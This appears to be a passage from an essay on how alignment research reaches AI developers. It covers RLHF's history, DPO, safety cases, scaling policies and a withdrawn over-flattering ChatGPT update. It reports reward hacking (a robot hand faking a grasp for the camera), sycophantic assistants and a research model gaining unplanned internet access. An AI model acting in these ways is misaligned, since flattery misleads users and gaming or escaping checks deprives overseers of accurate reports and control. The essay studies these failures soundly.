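The auditors' figures give this reply some support. The standards they cover all came after the benzene decision, yet the quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. The decision probably slowed regulation, but an agency that wanted to move quickly sometimes could.

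For alignment, much depends on whether the government or the developer bears the burden of proof. If a government had to show that a model posed a significant risk before it could delay a release, alignment researchers would be in demand, but developers could dispute every estimate while they kept selling the model. If developers had to show that their models were safe, missing evidence would count against them. Stevens pointed out that Congress had placed the burden on industry for some toxic substances, so a law that places it on developers is possible.

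### How human ratings got into chatbots

AI developers adopted their best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, without any law requiring it. Researchers developed it because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want from a machine but can often recognise it when they see it.

University researchers worked on training programs with human feedback before the large AI companies did. In 2008 Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin described a way for a person to train a program by approving or disapproving of its actions, and used it to teach one to play Tetris. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined a similar idea with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They presented it partly as a step toward safer AI.

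A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that predicted these choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. In one task, though, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object.

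| Year | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Applied the method to a language model, which learned to summarise mostly by copying sentences |
| 2020 | OpenAI | Collected better ratings and produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones |
| January 2022 | OpenAI | Made models trained this way, called InstructGPT, the default for its paying customers |
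| 2022 | Anthropic and DeepMind | Trained their own chat assistants with versions of the method |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Released ChatGPT |

From 2017 on, nearly every step took place inside a company, because the work needed large language models, paid raters and a lot of computing power, and few universities had all three. Researchers also took the method with them when they changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic.

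The method became standard because customers preferred models that followed instructions, not because researchers worked inside a company. That preference gave managers a reason to pay for the method unrelated to long-term safety. Critics worry about this capability spillover, but it is why the method reached products so quickly.

Academics returned to the subject once they could download models. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which describes a way to train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method was simpler and cheaper, and Meta used it to train its Llama 3 models the following year. The Stanford team didn't need to work at Meta or get its permission, because they had solved a problem Meta's engineers already had and anyone could test the solution in a few days.

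### What developers adopt and what they ignore

A method that mainly makes a model safer has less commercial appeal. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied one such method, testing whether good behaviour learned in one situation would carry over to very different ones. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

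An engineer could use this result immediately, because it compares several kinds of training and shows that the obvious one is misleading. Stinchcombe and colleagues had found that academics rarely gave managers such comparisons. The researchers also worked for Anthropic, which trains Claude, so they could run the experiments on its models and tell the people responsible for the next one. Outsiders could try the same idea on a downloaded model, but they would depend on someone at Anthropic reading their paper. The experiments don't show how much of this training Anthropic uses in its current products.

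With safety cases, by contrast, developers got the idea from outsiders. Alignment researchers had borrowed it from safety engineers, and OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases too. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI developers for leaving the safety argument until a model was ready for release. OpenAI's first review comes earlier than that, though still after much of the training.

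OpenAI made the change after a research model gained limited access to the internet and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Outsiders had been recommending the method for years, and the timing suggests that a good argument wasn't enough to get it adopted. The incident probably made managers more willing to fund it, although OpenAI may have been planning the change already.

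Outsiders have had some success in changing what companies do without an accident or a law to force the change. In 2023 METR, then part of a nonprofit Christiano had founded, helped develop the idea that a company should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy that September and thanked METR for its help. In May 2024, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish similar policies. Companies could accept the idea fairly easily because each chose its own thresholds. METR's founders also knew many people at the companies, an advantage that an unknown professor with the same idea would not have had.

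Developers have also ignored good work from inside the industry. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that chat assistants often tell users what they want to hear. Human ratings were part of the cause, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release. Some expert testers had felt something was wrong, but users in trials seemed to like the new version. After public complaints, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process.

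In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said his group had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. The team worked in the same company as the people who trained the models, but it could not make managers choose its projects over new products.

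### Location, profit and law

These cases suggest that researchers can influence a developer without working for it. Stanford researchers changed how Meta trained its models, while OpenAI released a flattering chatbot despite its own testers' doubts. The cases aren't a fair sample, though, because people write histories of methods that succeed, and there is little record of papers that no engineer read.

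Where researchers work affects which experiments they can try. Outsiders can often develop a training method on a downloadable model, but they can't change how a company trains its private models, and the company controls what they see. Developers seem most likely to adopt a method that improves their products or saves money. If it does neither, managers may overlook it unless there is an embarrassing failure, a public promise or a legal duty.

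Legal duties are still fairly new in AI. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A published framework gives outsiders something specific to criticise, as the EPA's guidelines did. But a company can add a task to its framework without making it a priority, as officials did with endangered species in their plans. Researchers would need to check how often a safety finding has delayed a release or changed a model, which developers rarely disclose.
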